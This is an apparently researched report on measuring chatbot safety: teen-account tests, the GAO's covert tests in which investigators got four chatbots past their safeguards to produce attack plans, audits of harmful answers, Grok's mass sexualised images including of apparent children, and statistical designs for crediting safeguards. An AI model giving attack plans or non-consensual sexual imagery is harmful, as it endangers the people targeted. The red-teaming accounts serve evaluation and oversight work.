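A three-hour linking delay is 0.03% of a year, so it barely reduces the reach of alerts over time. The delay could affect a larger share of serious cases, since some parents link an account because they are already worried. A safeguard that needs weeks of sensitive conversations would leave a much larger gap in protection. Common Sense Media suggests that a teenager with months of ordinary use might be no better protected than the new accounts it tested, but it didn't test an account with that much use.

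A safeguard that depends on account age or history may look absent in tests with new accounts even when it works well for established users. But real people open new accounts too, and the safeguard also fails for them. Testers should report the result as applying to the kind of account they used, and repeat the test with a second set of accounts that they have aged before drawing conclusions about other users.

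Old test accounts may be unusual in other ways. One of the institute's accounts sent 990 prompts covering 13 clinical conditions. Few teenagers would do this, so a system that looks for patterns over time might respond differently to a real child.

OpenAI's age prediction raises the same problem. OpenAI says it uses signals such as an account's age, its hours of activity and the topics discussed to identify children who registered as adults. Common Sense Media ran about 1,000 prompts over seven days on several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. None of the accounts switched to the teenage version, even after testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. The result is worrying for children who have just opened an adult account, but we can learn little from it about how many such children the system would identify after six months.

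Common Sense Media lists the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's affiliated non-profit, among the institute's funders, along with Anthropic and Pinterest. The institute says it has full editorial independence, and it gave ChatGPT its worst rating, "Unacceptable Risk", which is evidence against a bias towards OpenAI. But Anthropic competes with OpenAI, so readers can't assume that industry funding would bias the results in only one direction. The published prompt counts and account settings are a better basis for judging the findings than the list of funders.

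### The US government's covert tests

In spring 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, tested whether ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok would help plan an attack. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that the developers didn't know about the tests, so they couldn't give the investigators' accounts special treatment. The GAO ran one test on each chatbot. Two tests involved an attack meant to cause mass casualties, and two involved an attack on the electricity grid.

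According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November, every chatbot's safeguards reacted, for example by refusing requests or suspending an account. Investigators got round them each time and had an attack plan in less than 12 hours. They checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and judged the plans largely viable. The plans contained mistakes. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) mentions inaccurate maps and an attack date that matched no scheduled event.

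GAO said the tests were not statistically representative and that the results should not be used to compare the chatbots, because they were tested on different scenarios. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance.

The investigators got past the safeguards of all four chatbots, though they tested each only once. If only one such investigator in five could get past each chatbot's safeguards, the chance of four successes in four tests would be 1 in 625. People with these investigators' skill and persistence can therefore probably defeat the safeguards fairly often. The tests don't show how often less skilled people succeed, or how many try. Because the investigators kept going after refusals, the tests also don't show what share of individual requests get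 through.

WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic mainly questioned whether the chatbots gave the investigators any advantage over ordinary internet searches. The company doesn't dispute that a determined tester can obtain harmful content. GAO says that the information wasn't new, but that the chatbots assembled it within hours instead of weeks or months. To support that comparison, GAO would have needed a second group that planned the same attacks without AI. IBTimes UK reports that GAO agreed a controlled comparison would be useful but considered it outside the investigation's scope.

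OpenAI argued that GAO hadn't consistently separated what ChatGPT contributed from what came from investigators and outside research. MeriTalk confirms that investigators drew on outside sources and their own experience when putting the plans together. GAO referred OpenAI to its methodology and maintained that ChatGPT had provided information someone could use in an attack.

All four companies said they had strengthened their safeguards or were continuing to do so. OpenAI offered the most specific evidence. It replayed the requests behind 325 of the responses with its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI said generally refused more and gave safer alternatives. GAO's report doesn't independently verify this. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the investigators had adapted those requests to an older model, and someone attacking Astra would adapt their requests to it. A new covert test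 would provide much stronger evidence than a replay.

Simulated users can record a refusal as it happens, but they can't see silent monitoring any more than real users can. IBTimes UK reports that one company suspended an investigator's account after testing had ended. Two others removed parts of chat histories, and the auditors couldn't determine whether the removals were safety measures or errors. To measure silent monitoring, auditors need the company to tell them afterwards which test accounts it noticed and when.

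### How prompts and definitions determine the headline figure

In November 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had filed 20 reports of harmful answers with OpenAI a year earlier, published *Safety Not Found*, its own test of ChatGPT's protections for teenagers. According to Independent en Español's *ChatGPT escribió una nota suicida para un “adolescente”*, the researchers opened four accounts as 13-year-olds, in Ireland, the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, and linked each to a parent account. ChatGPT gave harmful answers to about 41% of their questions on self-harm and suicide, eating disorders and drugs. Parents did not reliably receive alerts, as Common Sense Media also found.

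The 41% seems to contradict Common Sense Media's finding that ChatGPT generally didn't provide self-harm methods or plans for restricting food. The two groups chose different prompts and counted different things. The Center called an answer harmful if it contained instructions, encouragement or other information that could facilitate one of these behaviours, or if it presented the behaviour as positive or normal. Such an answer counted even if it included a warning or crisis information. Common Sense Media's referral figures measure whether answers named a source of help.

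| ChatGPT's answer | Common Sense Media's referral measure | The Center's harm measure |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses and names a crisis line | Pass | Not harmful |
| Refuses and names no source of help | Fail | Not harmful |
| Gives harmful information and names a crisis line | Pass | Harmful |
| Gives harmful information and names no source of help | Fail | Harmful |

A chatbot that always refused without naming a source of help would have referral and harm rates of zero. Both measures would be correct, but parents who saw only one could form opposite impressions of the chatbot, depending on which one they saw.

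The Center's other headline figure, 82%, includes attempts to get round the safeguards, but it isn't clear what it is a share of. Independent en Español describes it as the result once researchers included those attempts, while Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) says the share of harmful responses doubled with simple bypass techniques. The figure could mean that 82% of the bypass attempts succeeded. If it instead covers all responses, plain questions can have made up at most 31% of them, because with more, the overall share would be below 82% even if every bypass attempt succeeded. Or it could be the share of questions that received a harmful answer on at least one attempt, which can't fall as testers make more attempts.

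The headline failure rate also depends on what counts as failure. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports on tests in late 2025 in which chatbots gave "actionable assistance" about 75% of the time and discouraged violence in 12% of cases. The failure rate is therefore about 75% if failure means giving actionable assistance, and 88% if it means not discouraging violence.

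For the same reasons, the Center's figures can't yet show a trend. PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* describes the Center's August 2025 test, in which researchers classified more than half of 1,200 responses as dangerous. The fall to 41% might reflect better safeguards, but it could also come from different prompts, accounts or definitions. To tell which, the Center would have to send the old prompts again and score the answers by the old rules.

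OpenAI replied to *Safety Not Found* that it was reviewing the results, but that the method didn't reflect typical use and testers hadn't applied it consistently across AI products. That is a fair objection to treating 41% as the failure rate for teenagers in general. It is less convincing as a defence of the safeguards, which exist to protect teenagers in crisis, who are not typical users. OpenAI could use its own logs to measure how often the safeguards fail, by taking a random sample of conversations in which teenagers show signs of being in danger and publishing the share that received a harmful answer.

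## How can several imperfect indicators be combined?

Logs, user reports, surveys and test accounts all have faults, but not all the same ones. Researchers can therefore use triangulation, estimating one quantity by several methods whose errors have different causes and explaining where the results disagree. Suppose a company wants to know whether an update reduced the number of dangerous answers its chatbot gives about drugs. The language model that grades its logs may miss slang, people who answer its survey may misremember, and its testers may write prompts that no real user would. If all three methods show a fall of about a third, none of these faults alone can explain the result.

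Combining three methods adds little if they all have the same fault. If the company uses one grader on samples from its app, its API and a public collection of chats, the cases the grader misses will lower all three estimates, and their agreement will make them look reliable.

Shared errors also reduce the benefit of averaging. If each of k estimates has a typical error of s, and the errors have a correlation of ρ, then:

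**typical error of the average = s × √((1 + (k − 1) × ρ) / k)**

Averaging three estimates that are each typically wrong by ten percentage points reduces the typical error to 5.8 points if their errors are unrelated. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the two extra estimates barely help, because the average is still typically wrong by 9.3 points.

### Four estimates of Grok's images

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on the social network X, where users can reply to someone's photo and ask Grok to alter it. In late December 2025, many users began asking it to undress women and children or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly.

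Three organisations and one researcher estimated how many of Grok's images were sexualised. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) describes an analysis by *The New York Times*. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) reports one by AI Forensics, a European non-profit. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces results from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, and The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026) gives results from Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher.

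| Estimate | Dates of the images | Images examined | What counted | Classifier | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 January | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | Two AI models, some results checked by hand | At least 41% |
| Bouchaud | 25 December–1 January | 20,000 | Anyone in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini | Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 100 images checked by hand | 53% |
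| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December–8 or 9 January (accounts differ) | 20,000, chosen at random | Anyone in revealing clothing or a sexual pose, or with sexual fluids | An AI tool and manual review | 65% |
| Genevieve Oh | 24 hours, 5–6 January | Not given | "Sexually suggestive or nudifying" images | Not given | 85% |

Chance explains almost none of the spread from 41% to 85%, because a random sample of 20,000 images has a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points, and a sample of 525,000 has a smaller one.

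Much of the difference comes from whether a study counted everyone or only women. Conger and colleagues counted only women, who made up 81% of the people in minimal attire in Bouchaud's sample. Multiplying Bouchaud's 53% by 81% gives 43%, close to the newspaper's 41%. If 81% of the sexualised images that the Center and Oh found were also of women, their figures for women alone would be about 53% and 69%, respectively.

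| Estimate | Published share | Share showing sexualised women | Sexualised images an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | At least 41% | At least 41% | 8,300 (women only) |
| Bouchaud | 53% | 43% | No total available |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 65% | About 53% | 11,400 |
| Genevieve Oh | 85% | About 69% | 6,700 |

Different definitions probably account for part of the remaining gap. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the Center included people in sexual positions or situations, so a fully dressed woman in a sexual pose counted for the Center but not for AI Forensics. The Center's definition was narrower in covering only photorealistic images.

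The classifiers differ too. Conger and colleagues used one model to find women and another to judge whether an image was sexual. An image had to pass both, so it went uncounted if either model missed it. If each model independently recognised 90% of the images it should have, together they would find 81%, and a true share of 50% would appear as about 41%. This may be one reason the newspaper calls its estimate conservative. Bouchaud writes that a manual check of 100 images confirmed the shares estimated by Gemini. But a sample of 100 has a margin of error of ten points, so unless the check compared labels image by image, it could not have distinguished 53% from 45%.

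Bouchaud's sample and the newspaper's overlap on only one day, 1 January, so the close match between 41% and 43% may be partly luck. On 31 December, Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini that Grok had made. Grok had posted 311,762 images in the previous nine days, and it posted more than 4.4 million in the nine days from then on. Six of the eight days in Bouchaud's sample came before this surge, and people who joined in later may have made different requests.

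Oh's estimate is the hardest to reconcile with the others because she reports the highest share of sexualised images but the lowest number per hour. If 6,700 images an hour were 85% of the total, Grok was posting about 7,900 images an hour, whereas the newspaper's total works out at about 20,000. The day she chose may have been unusually quiet, or she may have collected only some of the posts, in a way that favoured sexualised ones. Her two figures may also cover different periods, since The Star applies the 85% to Grok's images "overall". The newspaper and the Center both have images from 5 and 6 January, so they could calculate their own shares for those 24 hours and see whether 85% is plausible. Without that check or a description of her method, hers is the weakest of the four estimates.

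### How many images showed children?

The Center's best-known figure is that Grok posted 23,338 sexualised images of likely children. It found 101 such images in a sample of 20,000 and scaled that count up to the full set of about 4.6 million images, so each image in the sample represents about 231.

The sampling error of a small count is roughly its square root, which for 101 is about 10. A 95% interval extends about twice that far in each direction, from 81 to 121 images. Multiplying by 231 gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, so the last three digits of 23,338 are not meaningful.

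That range assumes that the Center classified every image correctly. A false-positive rate of 0.1% would barely change the 65% figure for all sexualised images, but it would mean that about 20 of the 101 images of children were misclassified. If the Center instead made no false identifications but missed a fifth of the real cases, the sample would have contained about 126 such images. Allowing for either kind of mistake, as well as sampling error, widens the range to between about 14,000 and 35,000.

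These error rates are assumptions. MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) says the Center combined AI classification with manual review. The manual review should have removed obvious false positives, but it would have helped less with missed cases if reviewers looked mainly at images the AI tool had flagged. Reviewers also had to guess ages, and nobody can reliably tell from an altered photo whether a person is 17 or 19.

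Bouchaud's data allow a rough comparison. Gemini classified 2% of his images, or about 400, as showing someone aged 18 or younger, a range that includes some adults. He checked these by hand and found 30 showing girls or young women in minimal attire. This is 0.15% of the sample, compared with the Center's 0.5%. At his rate, 4.6 million images would include about 7,000 of this kind.

The gap is too large to be chance, but there are good reasons for Bouchaud's number to be lower. He counted only girls and young women, used a narrower definition and covered mostly earlier dates. His count also missed any children whom Gemini had misclassified as adults. A cautious reader could conclude that Grok posted at least several thousand sexualised images of apparent children, and perhaps tens of thousands.

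### What all four estimates leave out

All four groups looked only at images that Grok's account had posted publicly on X, but people could also use Grok privately through its app and website. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) describes an analysis of 2,000 user conversations with Grok, most of which depicted nudity or sexual activity, and calls images from the private service far more explicit than those on X. Nobody knows how typical these conversations were. Even if the four estimates had agreed, they would not have shown how many such images people made in private.

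The estimates also leave out requests that Grok refused, so they show how much got past its safeguards but not what share of requests the safeguards blocked. If Grok had posted 50 sexualised images, the public posts would look the same whether it had refused another 50 requests for them, blocking half, or refused none.

The groups did not measure consent either. According to Engadget, the Center ignored the prompts, so its three million images include any that users created from text alone. Yet the AI-generated summary in the OECD's entry describes all three million as non-consensual. Indirect evidence suggests that many were. Bouchaud found that in 97.5% of replies that mentioned Grok, someone else had written the original post. But this figure covers all requests, including questions, and some people may have agreed to have their photos altered.

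The OECD entry restates the Center's estimate in different words, so it can't serve as a second check. Similarly, the three publications that report Oh's figure of 6,700 images an hour provide only one estimate. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported Oh's figures first, *The Star* reprinted the article, and Nolan's *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* (2026) repeated the figures in *Fortune*.

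The totals may also share a source. The Center's 4.6 million images over 11 days are consistent with the newspaper's 4.4 million over nine, since the extra days came before most of the surge. The newspaper got its total from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. Engadget notes that many such companies get their data through X's own API and considers that a reason to trust them. But if the API left out some posts, every total that relied on it would be too low.

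### Estimating incidents that nobody listed

Sometimes researchers have two incomplete lists of the same kind of event and want to know how many events are on neither. Ecologists solve a similar problem when they count fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them and release them, then catch more and see what share of the new catch has marks. This is called capture-recapture, and for lists of incidents it works like this:

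**estimated total = incidents on list A × incidents on list B ÷ incidents on both lists**

Suppose list A has 200 incidents, list B has 150, and 30 are on both. List B then contains 15% of the incidents on list A. If its 150 entries are also 15% of all incidents, the total is 1,000. The two lists together contain 320 different incidents, so about 680 would be on neither. With only 30 matches, sampling error alone could put the total anywhere from roughly 700 to 1,300.

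The calculation requires both lists to cover the same period and the same kinds of incident. Researchers also have to recognise when two entries describe the same event. If they miss ten of the 30 matches because the descriptions differ, the estimated total rises from 1,000 to 1,500.

The hardest condition to meet is independence, which means that being on one list must not make an incident more or less likely to be on the other. Lists of AI incidents usually aren't independent because their compilers read the same newspapers. In the invented example below, the true total is 1,000 incidents, and the press covers 200 of them. Both lists include a much larger share of the covered incidents than of the others.

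| | All incidents | On list A | On list B | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press coverage | 200 | 120 | 90 | 54 |
| No press coverage | 800 | 80 | 60 | 6 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 150 | 60 |

The lists are as long as before, but they now share 60 incidents, so the estimated total is 500, half the true number. Press coverage puts the same events on both lists, which makes each list look more complete than it is.

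Researchers can correct for this if they know which incidents the press covered. Separate calculations for the two rows give 200 covered incidents and 800 missed ones, which add up to the correct total. But the estimate of 800 depends on six matches between the lists. Four matches would give 1,200, and eight would give 600. If neither list contains any incidents that the press missed, the method can only estimate how many the press covered, and it leaves out the other 800.

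Copying is an extreme form of the same problem. If all 150 incidents on list B came from list A, the estimated total is 200, as though list A were complete. Researchers therefore couldn't combine the AI Incident Database with the MIT tracker, which reuses its records. A company's internal security reports and a hospital's records would be a better pair, provided they cover some of the same harms. If the compilers of list B instead look for incidents that list A lacks, the lists will share few incidents and the estimate will be too high.

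Developers could use the same method to estimate how many ways around a filter their testers have not yet found. Suppose one team finds 40, another working separately finds 30, and 12 of these were found by both. The estimated total is 100, of which the teams have found 58. Both teams probably found the easy ones first, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate, so the developer should treat 100 as a minimum.

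A third list helps because researchers can then check whether two of the lists overlap more than independent lists would. They still have to assume something about the incidents missing from all three.

### Reporting a range when nobody can check the assumption

Two lists contain no information about how strongly they depend on each other. Researchers can deal with this by calculating the total for several degrees of dependence and publishing all the results. In the original example, 170 incidents are only on list A, 120 are only on list B, and 30 are on both:

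**incidents on neither list = θ × (only on A × only on B) ÷ on both**

Here θ is an odds ratio. If θ is 1, the lists are independent. If θ is 2, the odds of being on list B are twice as high for incidents on list A as for other incidents.

| Assumed θ | On neither list | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 340 | 660 |
| 1 | 680 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1,360 | 1,680 |
| 4 | 2,720 | 3,040 |

In the press example, θ is about 3.4, so a value of 4 is plausible. An honest report would give a minimum of 320 incidents, an estimate of about 1,000 if the lists are independent, and an estimate of about 3,000 if they are strongly dependent. It should add that sampling error widens the range around each estimate.

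Even a range this wide can be enough for a decision. Suppose a regulator would open an investigation if there were more than 1,500 incidents. The total passes 1,500 once θ exceeds about 1.7, so the regulator only has to decide whether θ is likely to be higher than that. It probably is if both lists draw on the same newspapers.

The same approach works for Grok's private images. The table starts from the Center's estimates of 3.0 million sexualised images among 4.6 million on X, and adds assumptions, none of them based on data, about the app and website for the same days.

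| Assumption about the app and website | Sexualised images in total |
|---|---|
| None | At least 3.0 million |
| They made no more images than Grok posted on X | 3.0 to 7.6 million |
| They made the same number, and at least 65% were sexualised | 6.0 to 7.6 million |

Each added assumption narrows the range, and readers who reject one can use the range in the row above. A single figure, such as six million, would hide the fact that nobody outside xAI knows how many images the app and website produced. xAI could remove this largest source of uncertainty by publishing that number, without revealing any user's images.

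### When indicators contradict each other

The four conflicting estimates of the share of sexualised images average 61%, but this is not an estimate of any single quantity, because it mixes women with all people and bikinis with sexual poses. Weighting by sample size is no better, because almost all the weight would go to the newspaper's estimate, which has the largest sample but is deliberately low. Without Oh, whose sample size is unknown, the weighted average would be about 42%, with a margin of error of roughly 0.1 percentage points.

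Averaging makes sense when the estimates measure the same thing and differ only by chance. If two teams use the same rubric on separate random samples of 20,000 conversations each and find 30 and 42 cases of fraud, they can combine their results into 72 cases in 40,000.

For the Grok estimates, the groups could instead run all their classifiers on the same 1,000 images of adults. If the Center's classifier labelled 65% of them as sexualised and the newspaper's labelled 41%, definitions and classifiers would explain the whole gap between the estimates. If both labelled about the same share, the gap would have to come from the dates or from how the groups collected their samples.

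Some conclusions hold whichever estimate is right. Grok's safeguards let through sexualised images on a huge scale, whether the correct share is 41% or 65%. Oh found that the other five leading websites for such images averaged 79 an hour. Even if each of the five made that many, her figure for Grok, 6,700 an hour, would be 17 times their combined output, and it is the lowest hourly figure for Grok.

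Other indicators seem to contradict each other only because they count different things. Engadget reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January, which implies that 71% of the posts had gone. But the Center also found that images stayed available at their direct web addresses after the posts disappeared. Deleting posts therefore makes images harder to come across, but anyone who has saved the address can still open them. The share of images in minimal attire on X fell below 10% by mid-January, yet AI Forensics found that Grok could still make sexualised images on 20 January. These findings are compatible because the share measures how often Grok posted such images, while the later finding shows only that Grok could still make them.

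If a contradiction remains, researchers should look for a test that would distinguish the competing explanations. Suppose user reports of harmful answers fall by half after an update, while the rate that an automated grader finds in a random sample of conversations doubles. Averaging the two indicators might suggest that little has changed. But if the sample is right, users must be reporting a quarter of the share of harmful answers they reported before, perhaps because the updated app hides the report button. If the reports are right, the grader may be wrongly flagging the new model's style. The company could have people re-label 500 conversations from before the update and 500 from after it, and file 100 test reports to see how many arrive. If all the test reports arrive and people reject most of the grader's new flags, the company should correct the sample estimate before comparing the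 indicators again.

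## How can a change be credited to a safeguard?

When harmful replies fall after a developer switches on a safeguard, the safeguard may be the cause, but other things tend to change at the same time. The developer may have released a new model or retrained the detector that counts harmful replies. Press coverage may have attracted curious people who left a few weeks later. When Common Sense Media found fewer crisis-line referrals after ChatGPT for Teens launched, it could not rule out that OpenAI had also changed the underlying model.

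Developers also tend to add safeguards after harmful replies have risen, and such rises often reverse without any intervention. Suppose the rate of harmful replies varies from week to week between 20 and 40 per 100,000, with an average of 30. If the company adds a filter after a week at 40, the next week's rate will probably be closer to 30 even if the filter does nothing. A drop from 40 to 30 would be a fall of 25%.

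Nobody can observe how much harm would have occurred without the safeguard, so researchers have to estimate it from a comparison.

### How much do rates move anyway?

Williams and colleagues measured how much ChatGPT's misbehaviour rates varied from week to week while one model was in use, and how much they changed from one model to the next. The median week-to-week variation was larger than the median change between successive models, but above the 75th percentile, the changes between models were larger.

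This variation isn't all random. OpenAI updated the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation, while the models were in use, and some of those updates may have been improvements. But the variation seriously weakens before-and-after claims about modest changes. If a rate has moved between 8 and 14 per 100,000 over the past two months, a fall from 14 to 9 after a launch is within the normal range, although a company could truthfully announce a 36% reduction. A fall to 2 would be much better evidence that something had changed.

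Developers can check whether a safeguard caused a change by pretending that it launched in each of the previous 20 weeks and calculating the change each time. If six of these imaginary launches are followed by a fall as large as the real one, the real fall is weak evidence that the safeguard worked.

The detector also has to stay the same. OpenAI recalculated GPT-5's scores on its challenging prompts because its graders had changed since the model's original system card. Comparing the old scores with a newer model's would have mixed up the change in the model with the change in the graders.

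### Randomised holdbacks

The most reliable comparison is a randomised holdback, in which the developer leaves the safeguard off for a small group of users chosen at random. A new model or a newspaper story then affects both groups equally.

Suppose a service has 10 million conversations a week, and a filter halves harmful replies from 20 to 10 per 100,000. A 1% holdback covers 400,000 conversations in four weeks and should contain about 80 harmful replies, compared with 40 in a same-sized sample of filtered conversations. The difference of 40 has a margin of error of about 21, so four weeks are enough to show that the filter works, but not to measure its effect precisely.

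The design assumes that one group's treatment doesn't affect the other group. If blocked users open second accounts and some are assigned to the holdback, harm there rises and the filter looks more effective than it is. Developers should assign people to groups rather than single conversations, or a blocked user could start a new chat and get the answer.

The University of Technology Sydney article *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) points out that only the platform can run a randomised experiment inside it. The research it describes found that content from untrustworthy sources made up 1.1% of what the median US Facebook user saw, but that 23% of users received nearly 80% of it. If harmful chatbot replies are similarly concentrated, a small holdback (the group of users left without the safeguard) could contain too few of the users who receive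 most of those replies to measure the safeguard's effect.

Outsiders can run small trials of safeguards they supply themselves. In a field study with 45 people, *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested a tool that warns chatbot users about problems such as overconfidence and manipulative language. A study of that size can examine whether people notice risks more often, but it can't measure the effect on a harm that one user in 1,000 suffers.

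Developers can also compare two models on the same prompts. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) did this with a model that OpenAI had trained to refuse and one it had trained to give as much help as it safely could. The second model was safer on ChatGPT prompts where the user's intent was unclear. The two were about equally safe on clearly harmless and clearly malicious prompts. Because the prompts were the same, a change in users can't explain the result. But the comparison doesn't show what real users would do next, such as rephrasing the question.

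A with-and-without test may also measure only side effects. ChatGPT's "safety summaries" are meant to help it recognise risks that emerge over time. OpenAI reports that users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without them. This suggests the summaries don't make ordinary chats worse, but it isn't evidence that they prevent self-harm.

### When a holdback isn't possible

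In a staggered rollout, different groups get the safeguard at different times, and researchers compare groups that have it with groups still waiting for it in the same week. This works if the order is unrelated to where harm is rising or falling. If a company starts with the countries where misuse is growing fastest, the safeguard may look useless or even harmful. The best way to avoid this bias is to choose the order at random.

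*Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) used a staggered rollout and data on 1.5 million petitions to study an AI writing tool on Change.org. It found that the tool changed what people wrote but not what the petitions achieved. A safeguard could likewise change a chatbot's replies without changing what happens to users.

If everyone gets the safeguard on the same day, researchers can use an interrupted time series. They measure the rate many times before the launch, project its trend forward and compare the projection with what happened. Suppose harmful replies per million are 60, 58, 56, 54, 52 and 50 in the six weeks before a launch, and 42, 40, 38, 36, 34 and 32 in the six weeks after. The average falls from 55 to 37, or 33%. But if the earlier trend had continued, the average would have fallen to 43 without the safeguard, so researchers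 can credit the safeguard with a reduction of only 14%. This estimate assumes that the trend would have continued and that nothing else changed at the launch.

Difference-in-differences adds a comparison group that never gets the safeguard:

**effect = (change in the group with the safeguard) − (change in the group without it)**

In this invented example, a company turns on a filter in Ireland but not in New Zealand. The figures are harmful replies per 100,000.

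| Country | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland, with the filter | 40 | 22 | −18 |
| New Zealand, without it | 30 | 24 | −6 |
| Difference | | | −12 |

A before-and-after comparison would credit the filter with the whole drop of 18 harmful replies per 100,000 in Ireland. But if the Irish rate would have fallen by six anyway, as New Zealand's did, the filter prevented 12 harmful replies per 100,000, a 35% reduction from the expected 34. This estimate assumes that without the filter, the two countries' rates would have changed by the same amount, even if they started at different levels. Researchers call this the parallel trends assumption. It is more plausible if the two rates moved together in earlier months, although that doesn't prove they would have continued to do so.

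The estimate also depends on whether harm would have fallen by the same number or the same percentage in both countries without the filter. If the percentage would have been the same, Ireland's expected rate is 32 and the filter reduced it by 31%. Displacement could also distort the result if blocked Irish users changed their location to New Zealand. If they received three of the 24 harmful replies counted there, New Zealand's rate would have fallen by nine without them, and the same-number estimate of the filter's effect in Ireland would be nine instead of 12.

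*The Double-edged Effect of Banning AI-generated Content on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (2026) applied this design to a ban on AI-generated content in some Stack Exchange communities. It first matched these communities to similar ones without the ban, because communities that differ in size or activity may also follow different trends.

### Is it ethical to withhold a safeguard?

The holdback described above lets through about 40 harmful replies that the filter would have stopped. Whether this is acceptable depends on how serious the harm is and how much the developer already knows. Medical researchers randomise when they don't know which treatment is better, and they stop early if the answer becomes clear. A developer could reasonably test reminders to take a break this way, but it could not justify leaving a random 1% of teenagers without a filter that reliably blocks suicide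 instructions, just to get a more precise estimate.

But launching a safeguard for everyone at once is also risky, because it leaves no comparison group. If alerts to parents make teenagers stop confiding in anyone, the company may not find out for years.

A company can learn about a safeguard's effect without taking protection away. If it can't launch the safeguard everywhere on the same day, it can randomise the order. It can also test two versions against each other if it has no reason to prefer either. Existing thresholds allow another comparison. If a system alerts parents when a risk score reaches 80, researchers can compare what happens to teenagers who score 79 and 81. The two groups are probably very similar, and those who score 79 would not have triggered an alert anyway. The result would apply only to teenagers near the threshold, so it could miss the effect on those in the greatest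 danger.

### Has the misuse moved elsewhere?

All these designs can correctly estimate a safeguard's effect within one product and still overstate its overall benefit, because people may get the same material from another product. Measuring how often that happens requires data on the places they might go instead.

*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) tracked forums where people share sexual deepfakes before and after a US bill against such images passed in April 2025. It compared each forum section with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of comparison series chosen to match that section before the bill passed. Afterward, the section for AI fakes on one site averaged about 737 more posts per period than its control. This gap grew more than it did for any of the other 26 series. If the date of the bill's passage made no difference, the section would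 have had a 1 in 27 chance (3.7%) of ranking first.

This is fairly good evidence that posting there didn't fall, but weaker evidence that the bill or the closure of other sites pushed people to that forum. Starting the calculation on 16 March gives about the same gap, 763 posts, which suggests that the rise began earlier. AI fakes may have been getting more popular anyway. On a second site, posts in an AI section also rose relative to the control, but explicit posts tagged "Fakes" showed no significant change.

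### X's restrictions on Grok

X restricted Grok's images twice in January 2026, after the surge of sexualised pictures. On 8 or 9 January (accounts differ), it limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reports that people could still make pictures in the separate Grok app without a subscription. On 14 January, X announced that it had blocked the Grok account from editing images of real people in revealing clothing. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports that the block also applied to paying users, but Conger and colleagues found that it did not apply to Grok's app or website.

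The share of the account's images that showed people in minimal attire fell from about half to below 10%. But AI Forensics dates the lower figure to 13–14 January, so most of the drop came before the second announcement. X may have introduced the block earlier than it said, or the subscription rule may have changed who was requesting images. Verified users accounted for 22% of the images before that rule and virtually all of them afterwards.

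The change in users could explain the whole fall, but only if the two groups differed very widely. If verified users' share of such images had been 10% all along, everyone else's would have had to be about 61% to produce an overall share of half. AI Forensics could settle the question by comparing verified users' images before and after. Malaysia and Indonesia also blocked Grok on 12 January, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation the same day, which may have deterred some people.

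There is more direct evidence that X's block had some effect. Conger and colleagues report that after the block, Grok largely ignored requests to put people in bikinis, though it still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. A measure that counted only bikinis would exaggerate the improvement.

For Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images*, nine reporters gave Grok clothed photos of themselves and each other and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, often saying that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) on 14–16 January and 29 of 43 (67%) on 27–28 January, according to The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent*. Reuters could not tell whether the drop came from a change to the model, a change of policy or chance.

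Chance is a plausible explanation. Taking both batches together, Grok complied with 74 of 98 requests, or 75.5%. If that was the true rate throughout, the standard error of the difference between the batches is:

**√(0.755 × 0.245 × (1/55 + 1/43)) = 0.088, or 8.8 percentage points**

The margin of error is about twice that, or 17 points, which is larger than the observed drop of 14. If nothing had changed, two batches would still differ by at least this much about 15% of the time, according to an exact test. The data are also compatible with a real fall of up to about 30 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 82% to 67%, Reuters would have needed about 140 requests in each batch. It might have needed more, because some requests were follow-ups in the same conversation and so weren't independent.

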